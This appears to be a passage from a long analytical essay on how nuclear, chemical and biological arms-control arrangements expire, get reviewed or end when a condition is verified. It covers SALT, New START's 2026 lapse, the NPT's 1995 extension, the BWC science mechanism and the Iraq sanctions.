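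The agreement did not limit warheads. Both countries were developing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The United States had begun deploying them in 1970. In the talks, the Americans had offered to ban testing and deploying MIRVs if inspections were allowed inside the Soviet Union. The Soviets had offered to ban making and deploying them but not testing them, and the United States would have had no good way to check compliance. Neither side accepted the other's offer.

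By the late 1970s the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and 496 submarine-launched Poseidon missiles with about ten each. Their predecessors could attack one target each, or 1,046 in all. With the same number of launchers, the new missiles could attack about 6,610 targets (550 × 3 + 496 × 10). The Soviet Union first tested MIRVs in 1973 and was deploying them by 1975. Because its missiles were larger, it could eventually put more warheads on each.

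The launcher limit held for its full term, but the number of warheads it was supposed to help control rose steeply because the parties counted launchers rather than warheads. A ten-year or permanent term would not have changed this.

The Interim Agreement expired on 3 October 1977, before the two sides had finished negotiating its successor. In late September, each government separately announced that it would do nothing inconsistent with the agreement while the talks continued. These statements were not legally binding, but both sides kept to the launcher limits. With a successor in sight, neither wanted to provoke a build-up that might prevent it.

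### SALT II, which outlived its own date

The successor, SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, did limit MIRVs. It allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers at first and 2,250 later, with no more than 1,200 launchers for missiles with multiple warheads. These limits were to end on 31 December 1985.

A protocol to the treaty had a much earlier end date, 31 December 1981. It banned the deployment of mobile intercontinental missiles and of long-range cruise missiles launched from land or sea. The two sides could not agree on permanent treatment for these newer weapons, so they accepted a short ban and postponed the argument. The United States, at least, gave up little, because it did not plan to deploy land-based cruise missiles in Europe until 1983, after the ban was due to expire.

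SALT II never entered into force. Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty. Yet in 1982 Reagan said the United States would not undercut existing agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. Both sides stayed roughly within the main limits, including for most of a year after the treaty would have expired.

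In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be guided by the SALT limits, citing Soviet violations. In November the United States deployed one more bomber equipped with cruise missiles than the limits allowed. The Soviet Union said it would keep to the limits for the time being. Reagan based his decision on his judgement of Soviet conduct, and the 1985 expiry date hardly affected it.

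### Fifteen years of START I

START I, signed in July 1991, gave each side seven years to make deep cuts, down to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. The treaty was to last 15 years, so the final limits would apply for about eight of them. The parties could extend it for five years at a time, as often as they agreed to, and had to meet at least a year before it expired to consider an extension.

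The Soviet Union broke up five months after the signing. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine became parties alongside Russia because Soviet strategic weapons remained on their territory, and all three had sent the nuclear warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. START I did not enter into force until 5 December 1994, so its 15-year term ended on 5 December 2009.

Washington and Moscow chose not to use the extension. Both had cut their forces well below the START I limits, and both wanted a new treaty with simpler inspections. Russia especially wanted to end the permanent American monitoring of its missile plant at Votkinsk. The negotiators did not finish in time. The day before START I expired, Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev promised to keep working together in the spirit of the treaty until a successor was ready.

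By 2009, the cap of 6,000 warheads was almost unnecessary, because both sides could easily have stayed far below it, but the inspections were still valuable. Both expired on the same date, which led to the 14-month gap in inspections before New START took effect. The five-year extension would have avoided the gap, but it would have kept the whole treaty in force, including the parts both sides were trying to replace.

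### New START's last day

New START took effect on 5 February 2011 for a term of ten years. Besides limiting warheads, it allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Both sides had seven years to meet these limits. The treaty could be extended once, for up to five years, and Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it for the full five in February 2021, two days before the first term ended. Any further legally binding limits needed a new agreement.

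If one side thought the other was developing a new kind of strategic weapon, the treaty allowed it to raise the question in a joint commission. Russia was developing several, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, but the commission last met in 2021. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19, and they never resumed in the almost six years before the treaty expired, as AP's *With US-Russia nuclear treaty set to expire, Trump calls for new stronger pact* (2026) recounts. When Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he said that it could not allow American inspections while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia still promised to respect the numerical limits.

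On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides informally keep to the central limits for one year after the treaty expired. Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but the Russian foreign ministry said on 4 February 2026 that it had received no formal reply (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). In January, Trump had said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires" (DW, 2026).

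New START expired the next day, 5 February. Trump then wrote on social media that the treaty was badly negotiated and "grossly violated", and that instead of extending it, American experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". His Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, had said the day before that real arms control was impossible without China. China's foreign ministry replied that its forces were far smaller than the American and Russian ones and that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage, AP reported. It also urged the United States to accept Putin's offer.

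The United States and Russia may also have reached an informal understanding. On the day the treaty expired, Axios reported that their representatives in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing the limits for six months while they negotiated. Liang writes that Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, confirmed the discussion but American officials did not. Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described the understanding as a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic, and saw little agreement on what a future treaty would contain. The one firm result from Abu Dhabi was a decision to restore high-level contacts between the two militaries, which had been cut off since 2021.

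Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, told parliament on 11 February that Russia was still respecting the numerical limits and would do so "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. He said he had reason to think that Washington was in no hurry to exceed them. The United States made no matching promise. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, said on 6 February that the United States had nuclear capacity in reserve that the president could order into use.

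### Technology or politics?

DiNanno gave the fullest American explanation. He objected that New START did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which far outnumber those of the United States. He also wanted limits on all of Russia's strategic weapons, "both novel and existing", and on China's growing stockpile.

Only the novel weapons involve new technology. New START excluded shorter-range weapons from the beginning, and the American government accepted this in 2010. China's build-up is a much larger change, but it mostly adds weapons of a familiar kind. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, cite a projection of 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035 and argue that this, together with growing great-power rivalry, has made two-party limits structurally inadequate.

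That is a serious argument for a different treaty, but a weaker one for refusing a one-year pledge. The pledge would have left the United States free to negotiate with China during the year, and China could hardly have overtaken either country in that time. Someone who expected the limits to obstruct an urgent American build-up might still have refused. But Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiating team for New START, warned the Senate that if the United States began adding warheads, Russia could add them faster.

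On balance, New START ended for political reasons, as the Washington treaty had, but its expiry rule also mattered. The limits would lapse unless both governments acted to keep them, and one government preferred to wait for a better treaty. Under a rule like the Washington treaty's, the limits would have stayed in force until one party gave notice and two years had passed.

### Restraint without a treaty

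In 1977 and 2009, the two sides promised restraint while negotiating a successor agreement, but in 2026 they were not negotiating one. The six-month period reportedly discussed in Abu Dhabi would have ended in early August. On 5 August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), that Washington had declined to hold a dialogue under current conditions.

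At the end of September Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would need long and meticulous work by experts (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The Russian government sounded less eager by 20 October, when Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reported that Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, saw no preconditions yet for resuming a dialogue with Washington on strategic stability.

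The Shenzhen summit in November changed little. The three presidents promised a dialogue there but set no timetable for it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump told Fox News that morning that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China halted its build-up, and that this was "a hard thing" for him to do. Xi Jinping's statement offered one possible opening. The Arms Control Association observed that it did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China would negotiate.

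The day after the summit, Ryabkov said it might become a starting point but that there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well (RIA Novosti, *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям*, 2026).

For now, all three countries are below New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) proposes that each pledge to stay below it. Countries can count missiles and bombers by satellite, so the pledge would need no inspections, and none of the three would have to make cuts. Lewis admits that the old counting rules fit China badly, especially its many empty missile silos, and presents the pledge as a way to gain time for negotiations.

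Like the 1972 Interim Agreement, the pledge would limit launchers but not warheads. The United States and Russia can both add warheads to missiles they already have. Balzer (2026), in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, argues that the Trump administration would be right to do so now.

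## Dates that call for a decision

New START's limits ended on a date set by the treaty, but a treaty can instead set a date for its parties to meet. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has had one extension conference, which had to decide how long the treaty would last, and regular review conferences, which don't have to decide anything. The treaty bars all parties except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China from acquiring nuclear weapons, and it commits every party to negotiate on disarmament.

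### Why 25 years

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and their drafts of 1965 and 1967 gave it unlimited duration. Graham recounts in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* that several of their prospective partners objected. Italy's delegate said that future generations would live with very different technology, and that an "iron corset" that could not adjust might burst. The Swiss government thought an unlimited commitment was hardly conceivable in a field as fast-moving and unpredictable as nuclear science. It wanted a fixed term, with a conference at the end to decide on renewal.

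Besides the worry about technology, Italy and West Germany feared that NATO might dissolve and leave them without American protection, according to *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004). They also wanted to keep open the possibility of a joint European nuclear force, and they disliked a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots when the haves had not committed to disarm.

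In October 1967 Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for every government that had not given six months' notice. A state could then have left at each renewal without claiming that its supreme interests were in danger. The Americans and Soviets offered a different compromise in January 1968, which became Article X.2. Twenty-five years after the treaty took effect, a conference would decide whether the treaty should "continue in force indefinitely" or "be extended for an additional fixed period or periods", and the decision of a majority of the parties would bind them all.

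Some governments thought even 25 years was too long. Australia's prime minister did not want to renounce nuclear weapons for that long when his country could not know the future, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*.

### What if the conference failed?

The treaty took effect in March 1970, so the conference was due in 1995. By 1988 India, which had never joined, and Nigeria, a party, were saying that the treaty would expire in 1995. Graham, then the chief lawyer at the American arms control agency, argued that it would not. The text allowed the conference to choose only the kind of extension, and Egypt had accepted the clause in 1968 on the understanding that the conference could not end the treaty after 25 years. The parties could choose one last fixed period, after which the treaty would end. They could not attach new conditions to an extension,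 because that would require an amendment, which any nuclear-weapon state could block.

Graham also maintained that if the conference deadlocked or never met, the treaty would continue until a majority agreed otherwise. This is the weaker part of his case, because Article X.2 calls for a decision and makes no provision for the lack of one. In an earlier book, George Fischer had called the text ambiguous and interpreted it as letting a majority end the treaty after 25 years. The disagreement never had to be resolved, but the doubt gave governments that valued the treaty a strong reason to make sure the conference reached a decision.

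### The choices in 1995

*Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* (Selezneva, 2025) describes several plans that governments put forward before and during the conference. The plans differed mainly in what would happen when the next period ran out.

| Plan | Who proposed or floated it | At the end of the next period |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | The United States, Russia, the European Union, Japan and others | There is no next period |
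| One fixed period, perhaps 10 to 15 years | Nigeria | The treaty ends |
| Successive periods, each needing a positive vote | South Africa, in January 1995 | The treaty ends unless the parties vote to continue |
| Another conference after 25 years, with a vote on stopping | Mexico | The treaty continues unless the parties vote to stop |
| Suspending the conference and meeting again later | Egypt and Syria | The decision is postponed |

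The South African and Mexican plans look similar, but the treaty's supporters would have needed to win a majority every time under South Africa's plan, while its opponents would have needed to do so under Mexico's.

George Bunn, one of the treaty's negotiators, predicted in 1994 that most parties would favour rolling extensions. With these, the parties could keep pressing the nuclear powers to disarm and would not have to give up the nuclear option for good.

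### How indefinite extension won

In September 1994 the US government counted only 50 to 60 governments in favour of extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, which required the support of at least 90 of the 178 parties. Shortly before the conference, a campaign group counted 79 in favour and another 37 leaning that way. American officials wanted many more than 90 because they feared that a treaty extended by a thin majority would carry little authority.

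Graham, by now the American envoy for the extension, visited more than 50 countries, and Russian diplomats raised the subject with about 50 governments. Most of the doubters belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 110 mainly developing states, and Graham approached them one at a time to avoid negotiating with the bloc. Some of the persuasion was heavy-handed. Mexico had just received a $20 billion American loan and did not press its own plan. Venezuela dropped its proposal for a 25-year rollover and backed indefinite extension, and the head of its delegation resigned.

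The United States and Russia asked Canada to sponsor the resolution because they thought states without nuclear weapons would accept it more readily from another such state. More than 100 governments eventually co-sponsored it.

The opposition also contributed a good deal to its own defeat, according to the Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995). Non-aligned leaders wanted different periods and did not try to agree on one until they met in Bandung, Indonesia, when the conference was already half over. They settled on a 25-year rolling extension, but Benin and many other African states rejected it. Commercial interests also mattered. The larger nuclear powers implied that a short or insecure treaty could end nuclear trade, which worried Iran, Indonesia and South Africa.

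Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the conference, still wanted to avoid a vote, because he thought an open split would damage the treaty. Until 10 May, two days before the conference ended, delegates argued about whether to use a secret ballot. On 11 May they extended the treaty without voting. The decision recorded that "a majority exists" for indefinite extension, which let some governments announce a consensus and others say they had merely acknowledged a fact.

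### What the other states got for it

*The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes the package that included the extension. A second decision strengthened the five-yearly reviews, with three preparatory meetings before each. A third decision listed principles and objectives, including a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996, negotiations on a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals. A separate resolution endorsed a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Without that resolution, the Arab states would have insisted on a vote on the extension.

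The parties disagreed from the start about how firmly these promises bound them. Graham told reporters that the extension was legally binding and the other decisions were "politically binding". Indonesia's ambassador said that all three decisions had equal importance. Iran's ambassador called the result a "conditional indefinite extension", although nothing in the text would end the treaty if the nuclear powers broke their commitments.

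Signs that the other states had lost leverage appeared within days. On 15 May China exploded a nuclear device. The Acronym Institute reports that China had planned the test for early May, but diplomats persuaded its military to wait until the conference ended. In June France announced that it would conduct up to eight tests. Both countries had resisted Mexico's demand for a halt to testing and promised only "utmost restraint". "We should have held out for the moratorium language," a representative of one developing country said afterwards.

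The timing is good evidence that the pending decision had restrained the nuclear powers, at least for a few weeks. It is weaker evidence that the other states could have used the threat of expiry to win disarmament. Many of them valued the treaty because it bound their neighbours, so they would have hurt themselves by letting it expire. They had also had this leverage for 25 years by 1995, and were still complaining about slow progress. In August, after boycott threats and worldwide protests, France joined the United States in backing a ban on tests of any size. The test-ban treaty opened for signature in September 1996, as promised, but has never entered into force.

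A 25-year rolling extension would have given these governments another chance in 2020, but Covid-19 delayed that year's review conference until 2022. If renewal had required a positive vote, the treaty could have expired with no conference in session to renew it, much as the balloon ban did in 1905.

### Three failures in a row

At the strengthened reviews, the parties still try to agree on a final document by consensus. They agreed on 13 steps toward disarmament in 2000 and on 22 actions in 2010, and had also reached agreement in 1975 and 1985. The other seven of the 11 conferences so far produced no agreed review of how the treaty was working. These include the 1995 conference, where the parties agreed on the extension but not on the review, though Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995* counts that year as a success.

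The latest failure came on 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks in New York. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, did not put the eight-page draft to the conference because he saw no consensus. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces much of the trouble to a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the association that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

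At the 2022 NPT review conference, Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and at the 2015 conference the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even though they cannot ignore them. That seems sensible, but any government that cares more about a regional dispute than about the final document can still raise the dispute.

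Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Legally it changed nothing, because the treaty has had no end date since 1995 and needs no final document to stay in force. Any damage will come from governments losing faith in the treaty and eventually leaving it.

### Clauses that mention technology

Some treaties require reviews to consider new science. Article XII of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) required one review conference five years after the treaty took effect in 1975, and the review had to take new scientific and technological developments into account. The parties have since chosen to hold further conferences about every five years.

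Article VII of the Seabed Treaty of 1971 has a similar instruction. The treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor outside coastal waters. Its parties met in 1977, 1983 and 1989, and found no technical development that called for a change. A majority of the parties attending can decide whether and when to meet again, and they have not met since 1989. This was probably a reasonable way to save effort, since nobody seemed to want to put such weapons on the seabed.

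The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 required a review every five years, but the review clause did not mention technology. In a separate statement, the two sides agreed that if either developed missile defences based on "other physical principles", such as lasers, they would discuss how to limit them. In 1985, two years after Ronald Reagan proposed a large defence programme that included such weapons, his administration announced that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test them. The Soviet government and many American senators disagreed.

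This was the kind of change a review might have settled, but the next one, in 1988, ended without a joint statement. The American delegation used it mainly to protest against a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty. With only two parties, any new limit needed the consent of the government that wanted the weapon. The Washington Naval Treaty's technical conference had the same weakness, and five governments had to agree.

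### A biological weapons review, step by step

Before a BWC review conference, the Convention's small secretariat prepares background papers and governments can submit their own. No permanent body of scientists assesses the evidence. The International Science Council (2025) points out that the Convention has relied on ad hoc panels and occasional papers from national delegations. Delegates from countries with little biotechnology may therefore depend on what richer governments choose to tell them.

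The delegates then go through the Convention article by article. Governments make the decisions, customarily by consensus, so one delegation can block the outcome. If they agree, they can record how they understand each article and set up further meetings, but they cannot change the text. That requires an amendment, which binds only the states that accept it, and only once a majority of all parties have accepted it.

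Biology has changed enormously since 1975, and the ban has kept up quite well, mostly because of how it was drafted. Article I covers any biological agent or toxin, whatever its origin or method of production, in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The parties confirmed in 1986 that this includes artificially created agents, so a weapon made from a virus designed on a computer would be as illegal as one made from anthrax.

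Detection has not kept up. The Convention has no inspectors, and negotiations on a protocol to add verification collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The parties have also been slow to arrange regular scientific advice. Their annual meetings had a standing item on science from 2012, and experts met on the subject for two days a year from 2018, but the parties still had no body to weigh the evidence and advise them.

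### The long wait for a science adviser

At the Ninth Review Conference, in 2022, the parties took a cautiously worded step toward such a body. According to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the conference decided "to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism to assess science and advise the parties. A working group open to all parties would recommend how to do this.

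The working group also operates by consensus, and in December 2024 a single government blocked a package on the last evening of the group's session. A year later, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), the group again failed to finish and had to add a session.

That extra session, in February 2026, agreed that a committee of up to 25 experts would write the mechanism's reports. Agreeing on how to choose the experts was harder. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) describes a plan in which governments would nominate candidates, the mechanism's chair would compile a list, and the review conference would adopt the whole list. But the chair would have to start work before the conference had created the mechanism. Many delegations also wanted the experts to be independent of the governments that nominated them.

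In August the working group settled that the mechanism's larger body, the Review Group, would send the parties a report every year, and that each review conference would receive a five-year compilation. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the text of the final report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This agreement is provisional, because no government has to honour its agreement to any part unless all governments accept the whole text.

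Several of the remaining disputes have little to do with science. Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions. The United States has questioned wording about legally binding verification and opposed language on the geographical and gender balance of the experts. The report also covers a second mechanism, for peaceful cooperation in biology, and delegations have insisted that the two must mirror each other. A dispute over export controls and sanctions can therefore delay the scientific one.

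The working group has one session left, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists for 7–11 December 2026. The Tenth Review Conference follows in 2027. The working group's chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, wants a text that the conference can put into effect at once, because otherwise the parties might have to wait for the Eleventh, in 2032. He says reports of people using AI to design viruses unknown in nature are a reason to hurry. Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* stresses that even an agreed mechanism will need money, expertise and political support to be of any use.

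### How the chemical treaty updates its lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention has had a Scientific Advisory Board since the late 1990s, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no such body. The board's 25 experts serve as individuals. The Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Convention, appoints them from government nominees, so no conference has to approve the list.

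The Convention also has a quick way to change its schedules, the lists of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Any party can propose a change. The Director-General evaluates it, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council makes a recommendation. If the Council favours the change and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a party objects, all the parties decide, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus.

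The parties first used this procedure to add chemicals to the schedules in 2019. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two groups of these chemicals, and Russia made its own proposal. In November 2019, the parties adopted a decision on each proposal by consensus. The decisions added four entries, which took effect in June 2020.

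Two years and three months from attack to new rules is fast for a treaty with more than 190 parties. But Vil Mirzayanov, a Soviet chemist, had revealed the Novichok programme in the early 1990s and published chemical structures in 2008. Before the Convention's 2013 review conference, the board reported that it had insufficient information to comment on whether these agents existed or what their properties were. A standing panel of scientists can miss a weapon when the governments that know about it keep quiet. (The Convention already banned Novichoks as weapons, because its general prohibition, like the biological one, doesn't depend on a list.)

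The parties made these additions to the schedules between the review conferences of 2018 and 2023, both of which ended without a consensus document. In 2021 they voted, 85 to 10, that police may not use aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system, a subject on which the board had given advice. The chemical treaty has adapted better than the biological one largely because its parties can vote on specific technical questions at any time.

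### How long a review takes to respond

If a treaty has no end date, its restrictions stay in force when a review is blocked. Their supporters would want that if the danger is still there, but a blocked review also preserves any restriction that is no longer needed and prevents the parties from tightening the rules when technology makes the danger worse. A deadlock could be much more serious at an extension conference, so the majority rule in Article X.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty mattered a great deal in 1995. If the treaty had required consensus, any one of the 178 parties could have held up the extension.

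A rough calculation gives an idea of the delay. Suppose a new danger appears at a random moment between reviews that take place every five years. On average the parties wait 2.5 years for the next one. If each review has a chance p of reaching agreement, and one failure doesn't affect the next, the average wait for an agreed response is:

W = 2.5 + 5 × (1/p − 1) years

With the NPT's record of four agreements in 11 conferences, W is about 11 years. If reviews took place every three years, as in one draft agreement on AI, the same success rate would make W just under seven years. Both figures are probably too low for a technical change, since even the successful NPT conferences produced political commitments and did not change the treaty's rules.

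The proposed annual reports on biology would shorten the first 2.5 years of that delay by telling governments about a new danger sooner. The other 8.75 years come from failed conferences. Better scientific advice would shorten that part only if governments were blocking agreement because they doubted the science, but in 2015, 2022 and 2026 they were arguing about the Middle East, Ukraine and Iran.

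## Ending restrictions when a condition is verified

A restriction can also end when a named body confirms that a stated condition holds. Such a verification milestone has five parts: the condition, a way to measure it, a body that certifies it, a decision that follows, and a default if certification never happens. The UN embargo on Iraq, the 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea, and the destruction rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention handled these parts differently.

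| Part | Iraq | North Korea | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Iraq has completed its disarmament tasks | North Korea complies fully with its nuclear inspection agreement | A party has destroyed its declared weapons |
| Measurement | Inspectors compare Iraq's declarations with sites, wreckage and documents | Inspectors reconstruct past plutonium production | Inspectors watch the destruction |
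| Certifier | UN Security Council | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |
| What follows | The ban on Iraqi exports ends | North Korea receives key reactor parts | The duty to destroy is complete |
| Default | The ban continues | The reactors stay unfinished | The duty continues |

Certification would have lifted a restriction only in Iraq. In North Korea it would have released equipment. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention it completes a state's duty to destroy its chemical weapons, but the weapons remain banned.

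### Ninety days to disarm Iraq

The UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. When the war ended, it kept the ban to make Iraq disarm. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with ranges over 150 kilometres and its nuclear weapons materials, along with the facilities that supported them. Under paragraph 22 of *Resolution 687 (1991)*, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, chiefly oil, would have "no further force or effect" once the Council had approved a programme to compensate the victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had completed these disarmament tasks.

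The Council expected quick results. Iraq had 15 days to declare its weapons, and UN officials had 45 days to write a plan for collecting or destroying them. Iraq then had to hand them over within 45 days of the plan's approval, which would have put the deadline around July 1991. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled missiles and chemical and biological weapons, and the IAEA handled the nuclear programme. Both still had inspectors at work in December 1998.

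### Proving that nothing is left

In 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed large quantities of weapons with no inspectors present, which made the condition very hard to verify. Inspectors dug up wreckage and compared it with the totals Iraq had declared, but they could not always verify those totals, according to an UNSCOM report that Türk and van Walsum (1999) circulated to the Security Council in *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives*.

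In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. UNSCOM then obtained a large cache of documents showing that Iraq had misled it for four years, and had to revise favourable conclusions it had already reported to the Security Council.

Inspectors subtracted the weapons Iraq had used in the 1980s from those it had made or bought, then tried to account for the rest. In July 1998 they found an Iraqi document that listed about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs used in the 1980s than Iraq had declared, but Iraqi officials took it back. If the document was right, Iraq could have had 6,000 more bombs in 1991 than inspectors had been trying to account for.

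By then the inspectors had dealt with most of the banned weapons and materials they knew about. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) contains a panel's review of the results for the Security Council. UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had imported. It had supervised or confirmed the disposal of over 88,000 chemical munitions and more than 600 tonnes of chemical agent. The IAEA had removed all weapon-usable nuclear material by February 1994 and saw no sign that Iraq could still produce any.

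The remaining gaps were small by comparison. Iraq said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, well under 1 percent of the munitions UNSCOM had dealt with, and argued that the agent would have decayed anyway. UNSCOM then tested a dozen mustard shells from an old storage site and found the agent still 94 to 97 percent pure after seven years.

In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, because Iraq controlled the evidence and the Security Council had made Iraq responsible for full disclosure. A government that has destroyed its weapons without keeping records may be unable to prove it, but inspectors would be foolish to take the word of a government that has deceived them for years.

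More inspections could reduce the doubt but not remove it. The IAEA warned the UN Security Council (1999) that finding no indication of banned items did not mean there were none. (The IAEA's "broader conclusion" about a country's whole nuclear programme has the same limit.) Biological disarmament was even harder to verify, because Iraq had the knowledge and ordinary equipment to make new agents quickly even if it had destroyed every old one. Amorim accepted that complete verification might be unattainable and called the acceptable level of doubt "a policy judgement". The Council risked clearing a state that was hiding weapons if it accepted more doubt, or continuing to punish one that was not if it accepted less.

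### Who judges, and by what standard?

The members of the Security Council disagreed about the condition for lifting the sanctions. In May 1991, less than two months after the resolution passed, President George H. W. Bush said he did not want to lift them while Saddam remained in power. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that the sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations, and said Iraq had to prove its peaceful intentions. That November, President Bill Clinton said the sanctions would last "until the end of time" or as long as Saddam did. In October 1998 he signed a law that made it American policy to support efforts to remove Saddam's government.

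The resolution partly supported Albright, but not on the ban on Iraqi exports. Its preamble mentions Iraq's peaceful intentions, and paragraph 21 required the Council to consider the Iraqi government's "policies and practices" when it reviewed the ban on selling goods to Iraq. Paragraph 22, on buying Iraqi goods, has no such requirement. But the Council still had to agree that Iraq had met the written condition, and the United States could veto that decision without showing that Iraq had failed to meet it.

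Other members had interests in the answer. Iraq owed Russia billions of dollars, and Russian and French oil companies hoped to develop its fields. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), Saddam's government used vouchers for Iraqi oil to win support at the UN, and Saddam personally approved the recipients.

The inspectors' neutrality also came into question. In December 1998 UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was not cooperating, and the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services. Months after the strikes, Inter Press Service reported that Russia was still angry with Butler.

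Iraq illustrates a problem that *The Irreversibility Paradox* takes from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Inspections thorough enough to show that a state is complying may also reveal enough to help an enemy attack it. Saddam Hussein had reasons to keep inspectors away from some sites even if he had no weapons there, and the inspectors could reasonably treat his refusals as suspicious.

A certifier that knows the subject well but has no stake in the answer is hard to find. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, 14 of the 20 members of Amorim's panel came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. The panel recommended monitoring that would be "if anything, more intrusive" than before. The advice may have been right, but Iraq could hardly have regarded it as independent.

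After the air strikes, Iraq said it would discuss the return of monitors only once the sanctions had ended, according to the Arms Control Association. Monitoring therefore stopped while the sanctions continued. Under new terms set in December 1999, the Council could suspend the sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated with a new inspection body and made progress on a list of remaining tasks. Making progress was easier than completing every task, but a suspension that needed regular renewal was worth less than a permanent end to the sanctions, and Iraq refused the terms.

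The new inspectors entered Iraq only in November 2002, as the United States prepared for war. American-led forces invaded the following March. In May 2003, after Saddam's fall, the Council ended the trade embargo without ever finding that Iraq had met the condition in paragraph 22.

### Did the embargo outlast the risk?

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It found only a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. The embargo, which had impoverished ordinary Iraqis, had therefore continued for nearly 12 years after most of the hidden weapons were gone.

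Whether this made it a surplus restriction depends on which risk the Council was trying to control. The risk from Iraq's weapons stocks had fallen sharply by the end of 1991, although Iraq kept a secret biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, until UNSCOM had it demolished in 1996. Much of the risk from Iraq's ability and wish to rearm remained. The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once the sanctions ended and the economy recovered, mainly because of Iran. But paragraph 22 would have ended only the ban on Iraq's exports and related payments. The arms embargo and the monitoring of Iraqi factories would have continued, so the Council could have lifted the export ban without leaving Iraq free to rearm.

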